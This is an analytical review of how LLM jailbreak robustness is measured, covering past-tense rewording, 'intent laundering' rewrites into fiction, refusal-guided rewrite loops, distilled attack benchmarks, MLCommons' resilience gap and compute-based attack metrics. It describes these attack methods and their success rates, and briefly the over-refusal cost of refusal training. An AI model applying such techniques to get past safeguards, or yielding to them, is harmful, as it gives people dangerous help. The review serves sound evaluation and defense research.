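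| Refusals as a share of the fine-tuning data | Past-tense success within 20 attempts | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The model learned to refuse past-tense versions of requests it had not seen in fine-tuning, which supports the idea of a gap in the data. But by the time the attack success rate reached zero, over-refusal had risen from 3% to 22%. The number of refusal examples stayed the same throughout, so adding ordinary conversation kept over-refusal down, and the researchers expect that more data would improve the trade-off. True over-refusal may be higher than the table shows, because the harmless requests were apparently in their usual wording and so might not reveal whether the model had learned to refuse innocent questions about history.

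### Does the past tense still work?

Later tests suggest that some developers have partly closed the gap. OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's models alongside its own on 60 prohibited questions, each in about 20 fixed variations, including the past tense. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 resisted most variations but were most vulnerable to the past tense. OpenAI's o3 resisted it better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 failed on it much more consistently than the reasoning models. These observations were qualitative, and OpenAI's staff found that the automated grader made many errors, most often on Claude's answers.

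One answer that OpenAI lists as a failure shows why such results are hard to grade. Claude Opus 4 responded to a past-tense question with a general history of racist laws and propaganda, much of which could appear in a school textbook. The model answered the question, but its answer probably wouldn't help anyone spread racism today.

Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote 60 requests about crimes and scams in West Africa, each in English and Hausa and in four time frames, and collected one answer per prompt from each model, without feedback. A judge rated 60.0% of answers to present-tense prompts unsafe, compared with 84.4% for the past tense and 42.8% for the future tense. For GPT-5.1 in English, the figure rose from 38.3% in the present tense to 83.3% in the past tense.

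So the weakness still existed in late 2025, though its size is uncertain. The models gave unsafe answers to most of the requests even in the present tense, which suggests that many of these requests were milder than JailbreakBench's, or that the judge was strict. The 360 answers in each time frame also come from only 60 requests.

Said and Sani found that models responded more safely to future-tense requests than to direct ones, while Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found in 2024 that the future tense made every model respond less safely. The number of attempts may explain part of the difference, since the 2024 study allowed 20 for the future tense and Said and Sani allowed one.

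By October 2026, rewriting requests in the past tense had become a routine test condition. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) tested Gemma and Qwen models with nine fixed transformations of the JailbreakBench requests, one of which put them in the past tense. Other old attacks now work less well. Luo and Han tried three well-known templates that give the model a rule-breaking persona, and with five attempts per request, none got a harmful answer from GPT-4o. The plain wording got harmful answers to 7% of requests.

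### Taking out the alarming words

Golchin and Wetter (2026) argue in *Intent Laundering* that the base requests in AdvBench and HarmBench overuse "triggering cues", meaning words and phrases that make bad intent obvious, such as an open wish not to get caught. A model can then do well by recognizing these phrases. Golchin and Wetter add that even unskilled criminals rarely write like this. Their counts of common phrases show that the language is repetitive, but they don't compare it with real malicious prompts, so the claim about criminals is plausible but unproven.

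They also used embeddings to look for duplicates. More than 45% of AdvBench's requests had a near-copy in the set at a similarity of 0.95, and more than 11% had one at 0.99. At a looser threshold of 0.85, about 11% of the requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equal number of school math problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, with 16% at that threshold, compared with 3.5% for its own sample of math problems.

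The math problems are an imperfect comparison. In *LJ-Bench*, Tseng, Li and colleagues (2026) report that AdvBench's requests average only 12 words, and short commands that open the same way will probably have similar embeddings whatever they ask for. This objection is weaker for similarities of 0.95 and above. Tseng and colleagues also found similarities of up to 0.98 among AdvBench's requests about political campaigns, while the highest in their own hand-written set on that topic was 0.71. When Golchin and Wetter kept one request from each group of near-duplicates, 207 of AdvBench's 520 remained.

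To find out how much the alarming words matter, they had GPT-5.1 rewrite the requests, guided by eight hand-written examples. It replaced the words with neutral ones or with descriptions, and moved real people and institutions into fictional settings, while trying to keep the purpose and all relevant details. Golchin and Wetter then sent the original and rewritten requests to ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. If a rewrite failed against a model, GPT-5.1 received all the failed rewrites of that request and wrote a new one. The table gives the average success rate over the ten models, as a share of base requests:

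| Test set | Original wording | First rewrite | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (207 requests) | 3.86% | 87.54% | 96.47% (third rewrite) |
| HarmBench (200 requests) | 10.55% | 79.10% | 91.60% (fifth rewrite) |
| StrongREJECT (288 requests) | 3.54% | 88.06% | 97.95% (fourth rewrite) |

On AdvBench, the rate rose by 92.61 points, 83.68 of them (90%) before any feedback. The share was 85% on HarmBench and 90% on StrongREJECT. A tester who stopped after the first rewrite would have reached nearly the same conclusion about these models.

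The first rewrite also changed how the models compared. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o both refused or safely answered every original AdvBench request. After one rewrite, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest attack success rate of the ten models, 95.65%, while GPT-4o's was 81.18%.

Feedback matters more to an attacker who wants an answer to one particular request. On AdvBench, it could only help with the 12.46% of cases still refused after the first rewrite. About half of these succeeded on the second rewrite and 43% of the rest on the third, which cut the refusals by nearly three-quarters, to 3.53%. It is unclear how much of the drop came from feedback, because some cases would have succeeded with any new rewrite. To separate the two effects, Golchin and Wetter would have needed a comparison group of fresh rewrites made without feedback, like those in the past-tense study.

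### Do the alarming words explain the rise?

Golchin and Wetter conclude that the models refuse largely because of the alarming words. But the rewrites also moved requests into fiction, which is itself a jailbreak technique, and the researchers did not test the two changes separately. A model might refuse a neutrally worded request about the real world but answer it as part of a story. The added setting also means that these rewrites are not strict paraphrases. The combination works very well, but it is unclear how much of the rise comes from vocabulary.

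Scoring also differed before and after rewriting. For the original requests, GPT-5.1 rated only how harmful each answer was. For the rewrites, it compared the answer with a description of the original harm, and a success also had to be practical after reasonable adjustments. The second standard is stricter in principle, but the practicality rule removed hardly any answers. Without it, the AdvBench success rate after one rewrite would have been 88.16% instead of 87.54%.

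The comparison with the original harm is harder to assess. It should guard against intent drift, since the judge had to give a safer rating to any answer that no longer served the original purpose. But the judge also had to decide whether advice about a fictional world counted as help with a real crime, and it could have been too generous. The low rates for the original wording are more reliable, because a plain refusal is safe under either standard.

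GPT-5.1 both wrote the rewrites and judged the answers to them, so it may have missed places where its rewrites changed the meaning. The researchers work for Labelbox, which sells data for training and testing AI models and stands to gain if people lose faith in the free public datasets. This conflict of interest is a reason to check the work carefully, but it doesn't make the results wrong.

Golchin and Wetter removed near-duplicates before testing. They developed the method on AdvBench and HarmBench alone, then used StrongREJECT to check whether it worked on other data, leaving out the 25 requests that came directly from AdvBench. They also had three experts rate 100 randomly chosen answers. GPT-5.1 agreed with the majority of the experts 90% of the time on safety and 94% on practicality. Pairs of experts agreed with each other 82% of the time on safety and 77% on practicality.

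These agreement rates are limited evidence that the judge can tell safe answers from unsafe ones. If the experts considered 90 of the 100 answers unsafe, a judge that labeled every answer unsafe would also agree with them 90% of the time. Golchin and Wetter acknowledge that most of the answers fell into one category, but they don't report how many of the judge's errors were false alarms. Even if all of them were, and the sample was typical of the rewritten requests, the AdvBench rate after one rewrite would only drop from about 88% to about 78%, so judge error is unlikely to explain the result. The use of fiction is a more serious problem for the conclusion about alarming words.

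### What crosses the line

A paraphrase test most clearly becomes an attack when the tester uses the model's replies to choose prompts. Golchin and Wetter's first rewrites did not depend on any replies, so the success rate of those rewrites describes how the models handle one kind of rewriting. In the loop that follows, each model's refusals shape the prompts it receives next. Golchin and Wetter likewise call the method a jailbreaking technique only when it includes this loop.

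Selection can also happen before a study begins. People rarely publish rewordings that fail, and the past tense became well known because it worked so well on models such as GPT-4o. The 57% one-attempt rate is therefore poor evidence of how GPT-4o handled simple rewordings in general. This objection applies less to tests on later models, since Said and Sani, like OpenAI, took the past tense from earlier work instead of picking it for its effect on the models they tested.

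Retrying each request until it succeeds can also lower the measured success rate per attempt. Suppose that 12 of 100 requests never succeed and that each of the other 88 succeeds 65% of the time. This roughly reproduces the GPT-4o results, with a one-attempt rate of 57% and an any-success rate of 88% after 20 attempts. Now suppose the tester stops retrying a request once it succeeds or after 20 attempts, then divides the number of successes by the number of attempts. The 88 vulnerable requests need about 136 attempts in total, and the other 12 use 240. The result is 88 out of 376, or 23%, far below the one-attempt rate of 57%.

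A tester can avoid this error by recording the result of the first attempt on every request, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion did. An any-success rate is a legitimate metric too if the tester fixes the number of attempts in advance and reports it. Without that number, readers can't tell whether a high rate reflects an effective method or many attempts. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request with one that places it in a fixed fictional template. On Vicuna, the rewriting attack led by 32 points when it could collect up to 25 answers per request and the template attack got only one. When both could collect up to five, the template attack led by 50 points. The second comparison also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

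Testers can also turn a metric into an attack result through selective reporting. For example, if they try 20 rewordings of each request and publish only the most harmful answer, readers can't calculate the rate of harmful answers because they don't know how the other 19 attempts went.

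## Can attacks be turned into a fixed benchmark?

A tester can turn an attack into a metric by collecting the prompts it produced, ending the search, and sending the same frozen set to every model. HELM Safety, for example, reuses old conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team*, the benchmark uses the transcripts as 995 fixed test items, and a classifier judges each model's responses.

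Using a fixed set of attack prompts makes a test fairer, because every model is tested on the same prompts, and less work, because testers search for them only once. Anyone who has the prompts can also repeat the test, whereas small changes in the setup of a new search can greatly alter the success rate.

### Building a benchmark out of jailbreaks

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, automated the process. They started with 200 base requests from HarmBench and four development models, small open models used only to build the prompt set (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B). They ran four published attack methods on these models, pooled the resulting prompts, and counted how many of the four each prompt jailbroke. They then picked 500 prompts and tested them on ten other models, including newer and larger ones.

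They judged the finished benchmark by several measures. Effectiveness is the average attack success rate, as a share of prompts, over the *K* models tested:

effectiveness = (1/*K*) Σₖ ASR(*M*ₖ)

Separability is the share of pairs of models that the benchmark can tell apart. For each model, the researchers calculated a 95% confidence interval by repeatedly resampling the results, and they counted a pair as separated if the two intervals didn't overlap:

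separability = (pairs with non-overlapping intervals) / (all pairs)

Coverage is the share of the 200 base requests that have at least one prompt in the set. A fourth measure, versatility, is the any-success rate over all 200 requests, averaged over the models.

Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of picking the 500 prompts. The simplest was to pick at random. Another ranked all the prompts by how many development models they broke and kept the top 500. A balanced rule cycled through the base requests, taking the most successful remaining prompt for each one on every pass. A combined rule took the most successful prompt for each request, then filled the other 300 places with the most successful remaining prompts, regardless of request.

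| How the prompts were picked | Effectiveness | Separability | Coverage | Versatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 53.1% | 86.7% | 95% | 66.7% |
| By success | 81.8% | 71.1% | 77.5% | 66.9% |
| Balanced over requests | 73.3% | 84.4% | 100% | 85.4% |
| Combined | 80.3% | 75.6% | 100% | 81.0% |

HarmBench's own prompts had an effectiveness of 18.4% on the same models. Picking prompts by success gave the highest effectiveness but left out 45 of the 200 requests. As a result, the share of requests for which at least one prompt could succeed was barely higher than with random picking.

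It also made the models harder to tell apart, because scores bunch together near 100% when most prompts break most models. On the set picked by success, Gemma 2 27B gave harmful answers to 90.2% of prompts and Llama 3.1 70B to 93.8%. With 500 prompts, each figure has a margin of error of two to three points, so the intervals overlap.

The evidence for this trade-off is limited. Ten models make only 45 pairs, so the separability figures for random, balanced and success-based picking correspond to 39, 38 and 32 pairs. The pattern also did not hold in Zhang and colleagues' second benchmark, which they built from attacks that take several turns of conversation. There the balanced rule had the lowest separability (62.2%), while the combined rule had both the highest effectiveness (78.1%) and the highest separability (80.0%).

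### Why the scores can rank models but not measure their failure rate

The 81.8% figure partly reflects how the prompts were chosen, so it is not the rate at which these models fail under attack. Prompts picked at random from the same pool gave 53.1% on the same models, and the difference of nearly 29 points comes entirely from the choice of prompts. Similarly, an exam made up of questions that four earlier students got wrong could still show which of two new students is better, but not how much of the subject either one knows.

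Attacks written by people need the same care. In a 2025 competition run by Gray Swan (2025), a company that tests AI models, participants made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models and succeeded about 62,000 times. A benchmark built only from the successes would contain about 3.4% of the attempts.

This kind of selection distorts comparisons between models less, because every model gets the same difficult prompts. The comparisons are fair only if none of the models was used to choose the prompts, since a prompt chosen because it broke a model will probably break that model again. Models related to the development models could also be affected, though less strongly. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the set without the two Llama development models, the success rate against Llama 3.1 70B fell by only 0.2 points. Rebuilding it without Gemma lowered the rates for two other Gemma models by 1.6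 and 0.6 points. Any family bias therefore seems to be small.

The rankings still apply only to prompts that work on small open models. A model with unusual weaknesses could do well on the set because none of the development models shared those weaknesses. The prompts did carry over to at least one quite different model, OpenAI's o1, which gave harmful answers to more than 60% of them.

### Subtracting the baseline

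Some models answer plain harmful requests too, so a success rate under attack doesn't show how much difference the attack made. MLCommons, the benchmarking consortium, addresses this with the resilience gap. It sends each base request to the model both in its plain wording and inside attack prompts, has the same judge grade all the answers, and subtracts:

resilience gap = NVR(baseline) − NVR(attack)

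NVR is the non-violating rate, the share of answers that the judge labels acceptable. A positive gap means the model was less safe under attack.

The gap can make a weaker model look better. Here are two imaginary models:

| | Acceptable answers, plain requests | Acceptable answers, under attack | Resilience gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 98% | 80% | 18 points |
| Model D | 70% | 62% | 8 points |

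Model D has a smaller gap than model C, but it gives nearly twice as many harmful answers under attack (38% against 20%) and 15 times as many to plain requests. Its gap is smaller because attacks had less safe behavior to undo. The gap is zero both for a model that answers every harmful request and for one that refuses everything.

Something similar happened with categories of harm in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. Attacks raised the share of harmful answers about violent crimes from 1.56% to 16.67%, the largest gap of any category. For sexual content, the share fell from 20.31% to 17.67%, a negative gap. Yet under attack, the models did slightly worse on sexual content than on violent crimes. The 1.56% is also an unreliable baseline, since it represents only three harmful answers from eight models given 24 requests each.

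### The first version: 39 anonymous models

Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, reported results for a draft version of the benchmark, v0.5. They tested 39 unnamed open-weight models on 1,200 base requests in 12 categories of harm, then applied every attack in their collection to every request. On average, the attacks reduced the share of acceptable answers from 79.9% to 60.1%. Every model was less safe under attack than at baseline.

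MLCommons also converts the scores to grades by comparing each model with a reference model. Of the 39 models, 29 dropped by one grade under attack, six dropped by two, and four kept their grade. The grades are fairly lenient in absolute terms. On the scale shown in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a model can give harmful answers to as many as 23.1% of prompts and still be graded "Good".

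The size of the gap depends heavily on which attacks the tester includes. The two strongest attacks in v0.5 made models much less safe, while the weakest had almost no effect. All but one of the attacks made at least one model safer. The benchmark gives every attack equal weight, so adding weak attacks shrinks the gap. If two attacks each lower a model's score by 40 points, its gap is 40. If the tester adds eight attacks that do nothing, the gap drops to 8, but the model is no safer because an attacker would use one of the two that work.

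Goel and colleagues say that their grades are not an assessment of risk, since an attacker needs to succeed only once. Because they had a verdict for every combination of request and attack, they could have calculated an any-success rate, the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded, which is closer to an attacker's view.

### What changed in version 1.0

By October 2026, MLCommons had rebuilt most of the benchmark. The figures for the two versions look like a large improvement in safety:

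| | v0.5 (October 2025) | v1.0 (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 39, anonymous | 8, named |
| Base requests | 1,200 | 264 |
| Harmful answers, plain requests | 20.1% | 11.1% |
| Harmful answers, under attack | 39.9% | 18.7% |
| Resilience gap | 19.8 points | 7.6 points |

However, the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* warns against reading the smaller gap as progress. The choice of models alone could explain much of the decrease. The three models with at most 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the v0.5 result. That implies an average gap near zero for the five larger models.

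MLCommons chose both the requests and the attacks partly by their results. It sent about 12,000 public prompts to 12 models and kept those that drew a harmful answer from at least two. Among these, it favored prompts that most of the other models answered safely, and two reviewers then picked 24 requests in each of 11 categories. The 11.1% baseline is therefore not a typical failure rate for plain requests. For each of the 12 attacks, MLCommons tried several settings on three other models and kept the most successful. It later left one attack out of the results because the judge couldn't handle the answers.

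The final comparison was meant to exclude any model that had helped to make the attacks. But Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the eight models tested, had helped to generate prompts for one attack and to choose settings for others. MLCommons discovered the overlap only after running the test, and says that it may have made Qwen's gap look too large.

Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer harmful answers under attack than to plain requests. They may have recognized the jailbreaks and refused, or they may have failed to understand the altered prompts. The judge may also have missed harmful answers in unusual formats. These explanations have very different implications for safety, and the results don't show which is right. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points, which could be due to chance, because with 264 plain requests a baseline rate near the average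 has a margin of error of almost four points.

Attacks that used role play or fixed templates got harmful answers 35.7% of the time, and those that asked for the answer in a special structure got them 32.8% of the time. Encodings, direct commands to ignore the rules and small changes to the text got them 12.0% to 14.9% of the time, slightly above the 11.1% baseline. As in v0.5, the overall gap is an average over a few strong attacks and many weak ones.

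The new judge gives each answer two ratings from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful behavior as acceptable and one for whether it gives practical help. In most categories, a 2 on either counts as a violation, so an answer that only endorses a crime counts as a successful attack. StrongREJECT's rubric, which scores usefulness, could give the same answer a low score.

MLCommons checked this judge against 859 answers labeled by people, most by just one person. The judge missed 16.4% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the acceptable ones. At that false-alarm rate, it would have flagged about 37.9% of the benchmark's answers even if all of them were acceptable, yet it flagged only 18.7% under attack. Its false-alarm rate on the benchmark must therefore have been much lower, by an unknown amount, so readers can't use the published error rates to correct the scores. If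 the judge made false alarms more often on answers to jailbreaks than on answers to plain requests, some of the gap between the two scores could come from the judge's errors.

### Two current public trackers

On December 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a Safety Index covering 56 models. The index, described in the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), combines four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques. One of the public evaluations is adapted from *FORTRESS* (2025), for which experts wrote jailbreak prompts about threats to national security and public safety. They paired each prompt with a harmless one and wrote four to seven questions for judging the answer.

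The Safety Index is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers, with more weight on refusals, so a model that refuses everything can't get a perfect score. Unlike the resilience gap, it doesn't show how much the jailbreaks changed the model's behavior. It also combines two kinds of mistake, so two models with the same score could fail in different ways. Artificial Analysis limits the index to harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out areas such as bias, where the right answer is a matter of judgment.

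The index is meant to reproduce the conditions a motivated attacker would face. It tests proprietary models through their developers' services, but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that screen prompts or answers. This is realistic, because people who download a model can leave these filters out. But it also means a proprietary model could score higher than an open one because of its filters, even if the models themselves were equally easy to jailbreak.

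Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a jailbreak succeeds within one attempt. Its tests of chemical and biological misuse cover 54 models and include both single prompts and longer conversations. The company finds attacks through public competitions and keeps its test items private. These were the results for the newest models with scores on both tests in early December 2026:

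| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are low for prompts that draw on competitions with cash prizes for breaking models. But they measure single attempts, so they don't measure how many requests would succeed after repeated tries. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a ranking based instead on how much a reliable jailbreak costs.

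### Public sets go stale and private ones are hard to check

Once a frozen set is public, developers can train models to refuse its prompts or build filters that block them. Even if nobody games it, the set can lose its value as models improve and old tricks, such as the persona templates that Luo and Han tried on GPT-4o, stop working. The Stanford AIMS Lab lists the Anthropic red-team items in HELM as saturated, meaning scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish models well.

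*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* cites a finding from the BenchRisk project that most public benchmarks have almost no useful life. BenchRisk scores the reliability of benchmarks against 57 ways they can fail (Stanford AIMS Lab, *BenchRisk*). Several people worked on both projects, so the finding isn't independent support for keeping prompts secret. MLCommons also sometimes failed to reproduce the success rates reported in the attacks' original papers. It attributes this partly to newer models being less susceptible and partly to papers defining success differently.

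A falling success rate on an old public attack set could mean models have become better at recognizing harmful requests, or only that they recognize the jailbreaks. Putting harmless requests in the same attack templates would help distinguish these explanations. MLCommons says it may test the two kinds of refusal separately in future.

Keeping the prompts private protects against models being trained on them but makes the benchmark harder to check. MLCommons withholds the names of its attacks, the finished prompts and the code, and shows them only to approved auditors and researchers. So far, one of its member organizations has reviewed how it implemented the attacks. Other readers have to trust that the prompts still ask for the same things as the base requests and that the attacks work as intended. MLCommons also decided not to publish each model's results by category, because there are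 so few requests and the judge is so error-prone.

Secrecy also limits which models a tester can include, because sending a prompt to a company's chatbot puts the prompt on that company's servers. This is one reason MLCommons tested only open-weight models, which it could run under its own rules for storing data. It was also concerned that companies' terms of service might forbid such tests. v1.0 therefore has no scores for Claude, Gemini or the GPT models behind ChatGPT. Gray Swan tests proprietary models, but its private items presumably pass through their developers' systems.

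A fixed set of prompts, whether public or private, can't adapt to a new defense. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 8B trained to resist jailbreaks. It gave harmful answers to only 7.0% of the prompts picked by success, while the other Llama and Gemma models in the same analysis were above 90%. The training clearly stopped most of these prompts, but they were picked because they had broken four models without it. Prompts designed to get around this training might do much better.

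### Can testers just make new sets?

Zhang and colleagues propose rebuilding the benchmark when its prompts become less effective with age. The process is mostly automatic, so a tester can rerun it with newer development models and newly published attacks. In their experiments, adding development models and attack methods made the benchmark more effective.

Replacing the prompts would be of little use if it scrambled the rankings. To test this, the researchers made a new set that contained none of the original prompts and compared how the two sets ranked the ten models. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. If two sets disagree about the order of *d* out of *n* pairs of models:

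τ = 1 − 2*d*/*n*

The result was 0.822, meaning the sets ordered four of the 45 pairs differently. Doubling the size of the benchmark to 1,000 prompts changed the order of only one pair. The rankings are therefore fairly stable, but a one-place lead over a close rival means little.

This experiment doesn't show that a new set would undo the effects of training on an old one. The new prompts came from the same attack methods, and as far as the paper indicates, none of the models had trained on the original set. A model trained on that set might also refuse new prompts in the same style. Researchers could check this by training a model on one set and testing it on a regenerated one, preferably one that includes some new attack methods.

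Scores on a new set of prompts also can't be compared directly with earlier scores, as was the case with the two MLCommons versions. Testers can restore the comparison by running some older models on the new prompts. This is straightforward for open-weight models, whose files remain available, but companies often withdraw old proprietary models.

Regeneration works least well against new defenses. To produce prompts that can get past a defense, the tester would have to include a model that uses it among the development models, which would exclude that model from a fair comparison. The tester could instead develop the prompts on a related model with the same defense, if the developer provides one. Otherwise, the tester has to attack the defended model directly, with prompts made for it alone. Zhang and colleagues say that their benchmark is not a replacement for red teaming.

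## How is robustness measured when the attacker adapts?

Testing with a fixed set of attacks can make a defended model look far safer than it is. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks broke 12 recent defenses more than 90% of the time. Earlier tests of those defenses had reported failure rates near zero.

Adaptive attacks make it harder to compare models by success rate, since a determined attacker may eventually break all of them. In a competition that Gray Swan held in November 2026, participants succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest of 24 models to break, and 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would need 25 attempts for a 95% chance of breaking Nemotron and about 1,000 for GPT-6.1 Terra. A tester who allowed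 1,000 attempts would report success rates of about 100% for Nemotron and 95% for GPT-6.1 Terra, although GPT-6.1 Terra would take 40 times as many attempts to break. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the true numbers would differ.

### Rating a system by the effort needed to break it

Computer security has long measured a system by its work factor, the effort needed to break it. Anyone can break a cipher in principle by trying every key, so engineers estimate how long that would take. Ehghaghi and colleagues want to judge language models the same way. They argue that since perfect robustness is out of reach, developers should aim to make attacks require more effort than realistic attackers can put in.

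Measuring the effort an attack takes can show progress that the success rate doesn't show. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reported that the institute had broken every system it tested. The success rate stayed at 100%, but the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The time also varied by topic. It was about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

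### Reading a success-against-budget curve

A success-against-budget curve shows the any-success rate at each attempt budget, or at each level of spending. Suppose model E answers every harmful request on the first attempt, and model F refuses nine times and answers on the tenth:

| Attempts allowed per request | 1 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Model F | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

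A tester who allowed ten attempts would give both models the same score. E's curve is at 100% from the start, while F's stays at zero until the tenth attempt. The tester can read off the success rate for a given budget, or the budget an attacker needs for a given success rate. If a curve goes flat, extra effort with that attack no longer helps.

Attempts are a poor unit for comparing attacks, because one attempt may take thousands of times as much computation as another. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the elementary calculations a computer performs. Running a model with *N* parameters on *L* tokens takes about 2*NL* FLOPs. For an attack with up to λ attempts per request, they calculate two quantities:

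*R*(λ) = share of base requests that succeed within λ attempts

*C*(λ) = average FLOPs spent per request within λ attempts

The attack stops working on a request once it succeeds, so easy requests add little to *C*. Plotting *R* against *C* gives the risk-compute curve. The main summary is the compute at which the success rate first reaches a threshold τ, which they set at 50%:

*C*@τ = the smallest *C*(λ) for which *R*(λ) ≥ τ

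A second summary, average efficiency, is meant to show how much risk the attacker gains per unit of compute:

average efficiency = (area under the risk-compute curve) / (largest *C*)

As written, this formula gives the average height of the curve, which is a proportion with no units. The published values are in risk per trillion FLOPs, so they must come from a different calculation.

### What the curves showed

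Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten small open models with up to ten attempts per request. One attack picked from fixed templates, another had a language model rewrite the prompt after seeing each reply, and the third used the tested model's gradients. Only the last two were adaptive. These are the HarmBench results for Qwen3-4B and SafeRL, a version with extra safety training:

| Attack | Success within 10 attempts, Qwen3-4B | Success within 10 attempts, SafeRL | Trillion FLOPs to reach 50%, Qwen3-4B | Trillion FLOPs to reach 50%, SafeRL |
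|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| Rewriting | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| Gradients | 36% | 67% | Not reached | 189.0 |

The extra training made the model more robust to rewriting attacks but less robust to gradient attacks. Even against rewriting, SafeRL was the less robust model at low budgets and the more robust one at higher budgets, so a test at a single budget could have ranked either model first.

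An attacker free to choose would use the attack that works with the least compute. For both models that was the templates, and the safety training increased the compute they needed by only about 16%. Protection also varied by topic. With templates, reaching 50% on SafeRL took about five times as much compute for harassment as for cybercrime.

Later training can also reduce the compute needed to break a model. Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy from each stage of training, was most robust after the first stage of instruction training. Template attacks took 52.4 trillion FLOPs to reach a 50% success rate against that version and 25.7 trillion against the final one. The success rate within ten attempts rose from 50% to 90%.

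Larger models take more compute to break, partly because running them takes more compute. The gradient attack needed 20 times as much compute to reach a 50% success rate on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as on the 0.5-billion-parameter version. The larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so each step of the attack takes roughly 14 times as much compute, which leaves a factor of only about 1.4 for greater resistance. The template attack took 2.8 times as much compute on the larger model, and its success rate within ten attempts fell only slightly, from 99% to 94%.

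Attackers can save some computation by preparing prompts on a small model and sending them to a larger one. Prompts made with gradients on the smallest Qwen2.5 model succeeded on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B. The success rate rose quickly with computation and then flattened, so more computation on the small model would not have helped much.

The absolute compute figures are less reliable than the comparisons. With the lengths given in the paper, one call to the judge should take about 32 trillion FLOPs, but the reported total for reaching 50% on the smallest Qwen2.5 with templates is only 8.2 trillion. Ten steps is also a short run for a gradient attack, so "not reached" is weak evidence that a longer attack would fail. None of the attacks was designed to counter a particular defense. Ehghaghi and colleagues expect that attacks designed this way would make the models look weaker.

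### Counting calls to the model

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, count calls to the tested model because each one gives its operator another chance to notice the attack. Their metric takes a little off the score of every success that needed more than one call:

*Z*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ − *c*(*K*ᵢ/*N*)²)

*S*ᵢ is 1 if the attack on request *i* succeeded and 0 otherwise, *K*ᵢ is the number of calls after the first, and *N* is the most extra calls the tester allows. The constant *c* sets the size of the penalty. The cost-aware success rate is the average of *Z*ᵢ over all requests. Menon and Cheng set *c* to 0.2, so any success still scores at least 0.8. With ten attempts allowed, model E would score 100% and model F 80%.

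Three attacks were tested on three older open models, using requests from JailbreakBench. On Zephyr-7B, the discount for the number of calls lowered the success rate of a gradient attack with up to 250 steps from 53.0% to 45.1%, and that of a rewriting attack with up to 20 steps from 60% to 48%. The rate for a single persuasive rewrite stayed at 60.8% because it used only one call.

The formula's weakness is that the penalty depends on the share of the budget used. Nine extra calls lower the attacker's score by 0.2 points out of 1 if nine is the limit, but by almost nothing if the limit is 249. This helps explain why the 20-step attack lost more than the 250-step one. For the rewriting attack, the discounted rate is exactly 80% of the ordinary rate on all three models, so every success received the maximum penalty. The metric therefore added no information about which model took more effort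 to break with that attack. Reporting the number of calls directly would be more useful.

The reason for counting calls applies less to attacks that use gradients, because the attacker normally has a private copy of the model and no operator is watching.

### Why Security Cube uses several numbers

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, argue that cost is only one of several things a success rate leaves out. Their framework, Security Cube, has separate metrics for attacks, defenses and judges. Cost is the total number of tokens that the tested model and any helper models read and write, along with the time taken:

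token cost = Σ (prompt tokens + output tokens), summed over all rounds

They ran 13 attacks on ten models released from 2023 to 2025, using HarmBench requests. Here are five of the attacks on Llama-3-8B:

| Attack | Success rate (share of requests) | Average tokens per request |
|---|---|---|
| CodeAttacker | 57.5% | 889 |
| ReNeLLM | 66.0% | 5,682 |
| PAIR | 37.0% | 74,162 |
| ActorBreaker | 68.0% | 81,789 |
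| LLM-Adaptive | 97.0% | 444,005 |

The most successful attack also used the most tokens, 500 times as many as the attack that used the fewest. But using more tokens didn't always help. PAIR used 13 times as many as ReNeLLM and succeeded far less often. A sensible attacker would start with the attack that uses the fewest tokens and save the one that uses the most for requests where the others failed.

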